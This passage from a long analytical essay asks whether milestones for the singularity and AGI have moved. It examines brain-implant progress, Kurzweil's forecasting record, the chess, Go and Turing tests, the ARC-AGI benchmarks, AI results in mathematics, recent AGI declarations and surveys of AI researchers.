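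Speech implants have shown a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In 2023 a Stanford team reported 62 words per minute from a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got about 24 per cent of words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to 2.5 per cent with a vocabulary of the same size, at about 32 words per minute. People normally talk at about 160 words per minute. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, writes of patients communicating at home "at speeds approaching natural conversation", which overstates the speed if it refers to results like these.

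Neuralink now has a speech trial too. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant has produced audible words in the voice a patient had before falling ill. In July 2026 the company showed a participant steering a powered wheelchair by thought. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese technology outlet, describes this as progress from digital devices to physical ones but says Neuralink is still in clinical validation.

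Few people have these implants. Neuralink had enrolled 21 participants by January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicted that within a decade simple brain-computer interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do. If that means a billion users by 2034, Neuralink's enrollment would have to double more than 25 times, or about once every four months. Devices that need no surgery could spread much faster, though they pick up weaker signals because the skull lies between their sensors and the brain.

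The gap in capacity is just as large. *Halfway to the Singularity* (Letters from Prometheus, 2025), a review of Kurzweil's predictions, says the merger he predicts requires an interface with between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels. Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes. Reaching ten million by 2045 would take about 13 doublings, or one every 17 months. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 13 doublings would take more than 90 years. Investment may speed this up, but a forecaster can't assume that it will.

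More channels would still not be enough for Kurzweil's merger, which also requires machines to add something to a person's thinking. Neuralink's current trials aim to read signals from the brain. Its *Clinical Trials* describes active trials for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment, and an upcoming one that would try to restore vision. The vision implant would be closer to what Kurzweil described because it would have to send information into the brain, but it too is meant to restore an ability that most people already have.

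Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor, which he can use to open a chat window. The AI is still outside his head, as it is for someone using a mouse. Vance, who calls Arbaugh "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", therefore overstates when he says that, while other people use AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain".

Cochlear implants are a better example of joining humans with electronics on a large scale. They turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and more than a million people have received one. The implants have become ordinary, and few people would say their users have passed a singularity milestone. Nobody had to move a milestone to reach that view, because neither Vinge nor Kurzweil had said that restoring hearing would count as one.

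### The claim that phone users are already cyborgs

Some people think the merger has already happened. Musk said in 2016 that people were already cyborgs because of their phones and computers. Kurzweil has argued something similar for years. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that phones are "very literally brain extenders" and part of who we are. In the 2018 interview he called their being outside our bodies "an arbitrary distinction".

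Claiming that the milestone has arrived because people own phones lowers the bar, since owning a phone meets neither Vinge's criterion nor Kurzweil's. Vinge required users to be superhumanly intelligent, and Kurzweil predicted that artificial thinking would predominate over biological thinking.

However, Kurzweil did not use the argument to claim that his prediction had come true. When O'Keefe asked when the average person would have a brain connected to computers, he talked about phones, then returned to what he called the "actual question" and answered that it would be the 2030s. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he again treated phones as a slow forerunner of the real link and kept 2045 as the date of the singularity.

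His argument has some force. People type about 36 words a minute on a phone, slightly faster than the accurate speech implant of 2024. If the aim is to exchange information with a computer, a brain implant is not yet an advantage for people who can type. But if the boundary of the skull is arbitrary, crossing it can't be a milestone. Kurzweil would have to define the merger by what it enables people to do, such as how fast they can exchange information with a machine or how much better they can think, and phone users are still far from a merger by those standards.

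The best defence of the claim comes from philosophy. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happens inside the head, they argue, we should also count it when it happens outside. On this view, Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook.

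Clark and Chalmers counted a useful object as part of the mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and because he accepted the information when he wrote it down. A phone's calendar or contact list can meet these conditions, but a web search usually does not, because the user has not seen the information before and may have good reason to doubt it.

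Other philosophers, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that a tool can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. Clark and Chalmers make their case with the example of a paper notebook, so if they are right, people have been extending their minds for as long as they have kept written records. Clark drew much the same conclusion in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), where he argued that humans have always merged with their tools. The theory is respectable, but it makes the merger useless as a sign that the singularity is near, since the merger would have begun thousands of years ago. Counting farm animals as self-replicating products creates the same problem for that milestone.

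### Whether the merger milestone has moved

The merger of humans and computers meets the first part of the test, because both Vinge and Kurzweil described it in advance and said what it would have to achieve. It does not meet the second part, because no implant has made anyone superhumanly intelligent. Enthusiasts have mostly settled for less, although the complaint about moving milestones implies that people will keep asking for more.

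Kurzweil's forecasts have shifted in that direction. He predicted that nanobots would start augmenting brains in the 2020s, but they have not appeared. In his 2024 book, he instead expects the next stage to be the simple interface, within a decade, followed by the link between brains and the cloud in the 2030s. He has postponed the first step and made it easier, but he still expects the singularity in 2045.

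He also seems to have reduced the increase in intelligence he expects by then. In 2005 he wrote that the singularity would multiply human intelligence by billions in the mid-2040s, and in 2018 he still expected a billion-fold increase by 2045. In the 2024 book the figure is "many millions-fold". Slower growth in computing may explain the difference. In 2018 he said that computing power in the cloud was doubling every year, which over 30 years gives a factor of about a billion. In 2024 he said that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every 16 months, which over 30 years gives 22.5 doublings, or a factor of about six million.

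## Tests of machine intelligence and what followed when they were passed

Machines have passed several famous tests of intelligence, so we can compare what the same people said before and after a machine passed. That comparison isn't yet possible for nanofactories or brain mergers.

Many writers expect to find the AI effect, which the historian Pamela McCorduck described in *Machines Who Think*. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". In 2002 Rodney Brooks, then head of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a reason. "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical," he said, and people decide that it is just a computation.

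McCorduck also noticed that other fields absorbed the programs that worked, which left AI researchers with only the problems they had not solved. This relabeled the programs without changing the standard for machine intelligence. Machines that read handwritten addresses, for example, are just as useful to a post office whether or not anyone calls them AI. The critics she described are more relevant to whether the standard moved, but each of them may have kept the same standard throughout.

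### Chess and Go

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would only play chess. He guessed that such a program would have general intelligence and might decline a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

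IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the *New York Times* after the 1996 game, adding that he now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

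Here a named person did drop a criterion because a machine had met it, but he had a good reason. He had predicted that a machine that only played chess could not win, and such a machine had just won, so the result refuted his theory of chess and gave him little evidence about machines in general. He was also willing to question human superiority. In a 2023 interview, he said that recent AI had undermined some of his deepest beliefs about minds and that he feared it would soon eclipse humanity.

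Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. In July 1997 the journalist George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that a computer beating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. He quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and then by playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Johnson's article that April, *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*, stressed the work of the people behind the program.

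Chollet later turned this objection into a general argument about who deserves credit for a program's skill. The objection is a weaker reason for discounting AlphaGo than Hofstadter's, because nobody in 1997 expected a Go program to build itself. If the engineers' part in the win disqualifies AlphaGo, it would have disqualified any program that won, and a victory at Go could never have been a sign of machine intelligence.

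### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 the average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this game for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. Each interrogator held two five-minute conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and then decided which one was human. A machine that imitated people perfectly would be picked half the time.

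Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56 per cent with the same instructions, statistically no different from chance. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36 per cent and Llama 3.1 scored 38. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent, slightly ahead of GPT-4o without a persona at 21.

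Turing's 70 per cent was a forecast rather than a pass mark, but even the versions of GPT-4.5 and Llama without a persona met it, since interrogators identified them correctly less than 65 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard, an even chance of correct identification, and registered their plan before collecting the data.

"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025) does not conclude that GPT-4.5 has general intelligence. It argues that the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. "Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?" made a similar point in 2023, when GPT-4 was still falling short, and found that interrogators mostly judged style and personality. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block had already argued that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies, with no intelligence at all. Someone who accepted Block's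 argument then could dismiss the 2025 result without changing their standard for intelligence.

Proposals to replace the Turing test followed. In January, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) suggested a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge sets several days of computer-based work, and the machine has to do it as well as a skilled person. Ng thinks this is closer to what the public means by AGI, a computer that can do most or all knowledge work. He says openly that his test changes Turing's criterion from conversation to work.

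### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are better documented than any of the other tests, because the same few people designed them, promoted them and commented on the results.

Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. As of 5 December 2024, the best score in the annual competition was 55.5 per cent, short of the 85 per cent target. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called the benchmark the most important unsolved one in AI, because it tried to measure generalisation to new tasks, "the essence of intelligence".

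Fifteen days later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said people would have to update all their intuitions about AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). But he also wrote that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI" (quoted in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and he proposed a new version.

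Readers of the phrase "the essence of intelligence" two weeks earlier might have expected a pass to count for more. Still, Chollet did raise his opinion of the machines, which someone merely protecting a conclusion would have avoided. He also said the series should end when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI will be here.

The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but used more complicated rules, so an average puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, o3 on a medium setting solved about 3 per cent of the puzzles, and an average person solved 60 per cent. In early December ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model it had verified and 54 per cent for a system built around a model.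 The foundation added that AGI still needed new ideas.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on the third version, explains how a model could score well on both earlier versions without the ability they were meant to test. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. As evidence, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the number code for colours found in ARC files, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This explanation is specific and others can check it, as a fair revision requires, but it does not show how much of any score came from such training.

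The third version, from March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and even the goal for themselves. If a fairly typical successful tester needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a limited bonus for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions earn 25 per cent, and ten times as many earn 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

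ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for frontier AI. The human figure is generous. The foundation kept a game if at least two of ten testers finished it, so some people can finish each game, but an average person would not finish them all. The machines' scores were still very low. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

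### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it receives and remembers. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations.

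The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its talk of an AGI era on the higher score. The foundation had planned in March to publish official scores without a harness, so reporting the 99.9 per cent relaxed its rule. But OpenAI had objected to the testing conditions before it had Astra's result to defend. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that an earlier model could finish all six levels of a game if it kept its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. Human testers kept their train of thought between moves, so the harness that preserves reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. The 62.7 per cent is still the better figure for comparing companies, because every model gets the same harness.

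In its technical paper, the ARC Prize foundation had said an AI would beat the test by matching human efficiency, on average, in private games it had never seen. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because it had said at the launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

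That wording appears in neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper. However, Lukas Donkers, a game developer on the project, did give the caution while every leading model was still below 1 per cent. He said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not as long as the test stood unsolved.

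The ARC Prize foundation's slogans were less careful. Its website says that we can declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In the spring, its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced "We do not yet have AGI" and offered its data on human players as proof. Astra then beat those players on the foundation's chosen measure of efficiency. ARC Prize now points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. This difference is a sound reason for caution, but it already existed when the paper made its announcement.

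Donkers also personally predicted that only a system from a completely new paradigm would saturate the test, and that a big laboratory would not do it with money and computing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which were already standard methods. ARC Prize admits that it was also wrong to expect efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after AI could finish the games.

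The ARC Prize Foundation has been open about its plans for more tests. Its technical paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that the foundation planned yearly versions of the test, up to the fifth.

The next version could nevertheless change the standard. So far, the designers have used tasks that ordinary people can do without training, but ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. Few untrained people could redesign an AI in a 90-minute session. A machine that failed such a test might still do everything ordinary people can, so Chollet's rule for ending the series would no longer fit.

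### Mathematics

Machines passed the major landmarks of mathematics only in 2026, and mathematicians are still arguing about what that implies. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that mathematicians were not impressed. A natural objection was that contest problems, unlike research problems, have known solutions.

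That objection did not last a year. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem about 80 years old. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) sorted AI's advances into two groups: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

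Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and say that the companies' race to solve them harms mathematics.

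They argue that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, a solved problem may no longer mean that anyone understands more.

Mathematicians did not invent this view to belittle machines. The Fields medallist William Thurston wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). In July 2026, after the first famous results but before Navier–Stokes, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the field needed to ask philosophical questions about its goals (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI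 invasion*, reports that Tao has become much more worried about AI companies since appearing in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. This change of mind concerns the companies and does not show that he once valued theorems for their own sake.

Mathematicians' behaviour is harder to defend than their philosophy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes an unwritten rule that the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, and that writing which explains other people's work counts against its author. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Levent Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The mismatch between philosophy and behaviour mattered less when a person who proved a hard theorem usually understood it.

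The other response, by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen adds that if AI can solve celebrated problems fairly easily, we have discovered that they did not require exceptional human ingenuity. Hofstadter came to the same conclusion about chess, but Nguyen welcomes it.

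The medallists were writing about the purpose of mathematics and did not deny that AI is intelligent, so they have not raised the bar for machine intelligence. But anyone who wants to use "understanding" as the next test for AI will need a criterion that the declaration does not provide. Doğan asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proofs and stay bad at the rest. If AI also wrote the simplified proofs and the textbooks, it is unclear whether the signatories would accept that as the understanding they have in mind.

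### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Hassabis was already asking AI to do more than solve problems before it solved these. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, which dates from 2025 or earlier, he said that his benchmark for AGI had always included inventing scientific hypotheses and conjectures as well as proving existing ones. He asked whether a machine that could play Go like a world champion could also have invented the game.

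By February 2026 he had a more exact test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports his proposal to train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he does not consider solving an equation or a conjecture enough.

Few people who doubt that AGI has arrived say what would convince them, so this is a valuable commitment. But the test would be hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, later physics could slip in through misdated documents, and the researchers would know which answer they wanted. The starting date also gives the machine some help, because Einstein had published the idea in 1907 that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, and by 1911 he had predicted that gravity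 bends light.

Failing this test would mean little, since nearly every human would fail it too. Hassabis can reply that he defines AGI by all the cognitive abilities people have, including Einstein's. That position is consistent, but it sets a much higher standard than ARC-AGI, which uses the ability of an ordinary person.

### Declarations that AGI has arrived

Other people have stopped adding requirements and announced that AGI exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that AI researchers redrew the boundary between machines and people after chess, Go and the first chatbots to keep the two apart, but that the leading laboratories are now trying to erase it.

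Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made an early case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models were general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations.

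Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks language is the key to generality, because predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser objects that human language does not work like this, since people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. But the objection does not settle much about machines, whose abilities may depend on each other differently.

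Whether Agüera y Arcas and Norvig lowered the standard for AGI depends on which earlier definition is used. Many who used the term in the early 2000s meant only a system that was general where earlier programs were narrow, and GPT-3 or GPT-4 may well qualify under that definition. OpenAI's 2018 definition required a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which the models of 2023 were far from doing.

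In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made a more demanding argument in *Nature*, under the title *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They required AGI to have breadth across many subjects and enough depth in each, and concluded that current models had both. They argued that AGI did not have to be perfect or know everything, because no individual human is perfect or knows everything, and that it did not have to think like a person, because an intelligent alien might not either.

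This argument's strength is that it applies one standard to people and machines, but its weak point is the evidence. Exam results and conversations show breadth and depth in people, but Chollet had argued since 2019 that they do not show the same in a machine with vast training data. Chen and his colleagues reply that a system can learn slowly and still be intelligent. The two sides agree about much of what AI can do but disagree about whether efficient learning is part of intelligence.

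The declarations that followed Astra offered less to examine. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both men lead companies that profit when customers believe in AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had given a criterion in March 2024, when he said that AGI could come within five years if it meant passing the tests that people take. He might have argued in 2026 that AI had met that criterion early, but he named no criterion, so his statement can't be checked.

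The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including the ten tasks of Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. It found no direct evidence for some tests, and for others, such as Turing's game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The scores that OpenAI did report ranged from 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench to 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

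It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only formalised and checked the proof, so citing it as evidence that Astra is AGI credits Astra with another model's work.

Companies' published definitions of AGI do not help much. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares OpenAI's 2018 definition with Microsoft's, which describes AGI as matching people at all tasks, and Google's, which requires matching them at most cognitive tasks. None specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best one. Elon Musk argued in court filings that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, but he had a reason to favor a low threshold because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the term legal force.

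Meanwhile, the popular meaning of "AGI" has drifted upwards. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term when they mean superintelligence, or when they want to know whether a machine is conscious. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term, always saw the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to something higher. He has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. That would be a serious criticism of a superintelligence, but not of a machine that is only supposed to match people. He also says it lacks a creative spark, which could be an objection at either level once there is a way to test for it.

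## Forecasters' records and expert surveys

To check whether predicted dates keep moving later, we need forecasters who wrote down what they expected and by when. Kurzweil made hundreds of such predictions.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) grades 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought good enough because the book dated its predictions by decade. With those 12 counted as correct, his score was 86 per cent.

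*Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the account of 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

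These percentages depend on how the grader counts predictions. In January 2010 Kurzweil told a critic that the book made 108 predictions for 2009, but by October he counted 147. One of Armstrong's volunteers pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and the volunteer marked one false and the other true, but it would have failed as a single prediction.

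Loose wording also leaves room for generous grading. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie complained that most of Kurzweil's predictions have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to fit in our clothing. Rennie replied that if Kurzweil meant phones and tablets, computers had already disappeared when he made the prediction. Kurzweil also counted his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009 as correct, although a 2008 market survey expected them to reach only about 6 per cent of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

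Kurzweil objected that critics pick out a few failures and ignore his successes. This is a reasonable reply to the blogger who had listed seven doubtful predictions, but not to Armstrong, who had volunteers grade the whole set.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Letters from Prometheus reports that 24 per cent of the statements were accurate and 67 per cent were false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. All five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Armstrong still suspected that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse.

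According to Letters from Prometheus, many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. He may therefore be right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. If he is always ten years early, his 1999 predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If change happens at half the speed he expects, they should take 40 years instead of 20 and come true by 2039. The difference is larger for more distant forecasts, so one made in 2005 for 2045 would slip to 2055 in the first case and 2085 in the second.

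### The years 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has not moved his two main dates. In his 2024 book, as in 2005, he expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

But one of the trends behind those dates has fallen well short. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second by 2023. Letters from Prometheus notes that, by his own data, the real figure was about a hundred times lower. At the pace he reported in 2024, with computing per dollar doubling every 16 months, a hundredfold increase would take almost nine years.

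The gap for 2045 is much wider. Kurzweil's forecast for the mid-2040s was 10^26 calculations per second for a thousand dollars. Reaching that from 10^14 in 2023 would take about 40 doublings in 22 years, or one every six or seven months. Letters from Prometheus calls 10^15 or 10^16 much more likely and notes that the 2024 book gives no figures for the future trend. Kurzweil has kept the date but now promises less for it, as his smaller figure for the gain in intelligence also shows.

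The 2029 date has held up better, partly because AI companies made up for expensive computing by buying enormous amounts of it. One reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but is much more accurate about software.

Vinge's forecast window of 2005 to 2030 has not moved either and has about four years left. Neither man's forecast has expired yet, unlike the population forecast for November 2026 and the nanotechnology forecasts for 2015 and 2025.

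### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

People who complain that the dates keep receding usually mean the whole field's dates. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this complaint on 257 AI predictions that two other researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

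Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that predictions of human-level AI clustered 16 to 25 years after the date they were made. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a prediction, thinking it showed whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' grouping of the forecasters.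 This time 36 per cent of all predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54 per cent among people working specifically on AGI and 27 per cent among other AI researchers.

The cluster alone doesn't show that the date recedes, since the forecasters could all have been writing at about the same time. AI Impacts (2015) compared the year of each prediction with the number of years the forecaster expected to wait. If everyone had been aiming at the same year, later forecasters would have given shorter waits, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. The correlation was 0.13, so the expected wait hardly changed and the predicted date moved later by about a year each year.

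This is evidence that the group's predicted date has receded, but only weak evidence that individuals postponed theirs. The forecasters also weren't very diverse. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts it had graphed came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The early scientists' dates could have passed and the futurists could have supplied later ones without anyone postponing a forecast.

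Even a forecaster who never changes their mind can honestly say "twenty years" every year. Suppose they think AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after 20 years is

0.966^20 ≈ 0.5,

so their median date, the one with even odds, is 20 years away. If a year passes without AI, the odds for the next 20 years are the same as before, and the median moves a year later. But they can't go on like this forever. After 60 years without AI, they have seen something that they should have given a probability of 0.5³, or one in eight. They should start to suspect that 3.4 per cent was too high.

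Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kelly named in 2007 and which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17 per cent would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, though the law implies that older people should predict shorter waits.

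Public predictions are a biased sample in another way, because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which 352 researchers (21 per cent of those invited) answered. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

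Some participants estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were to ignore whether anyone would use the machines. The table also includes the year by which researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper.

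| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

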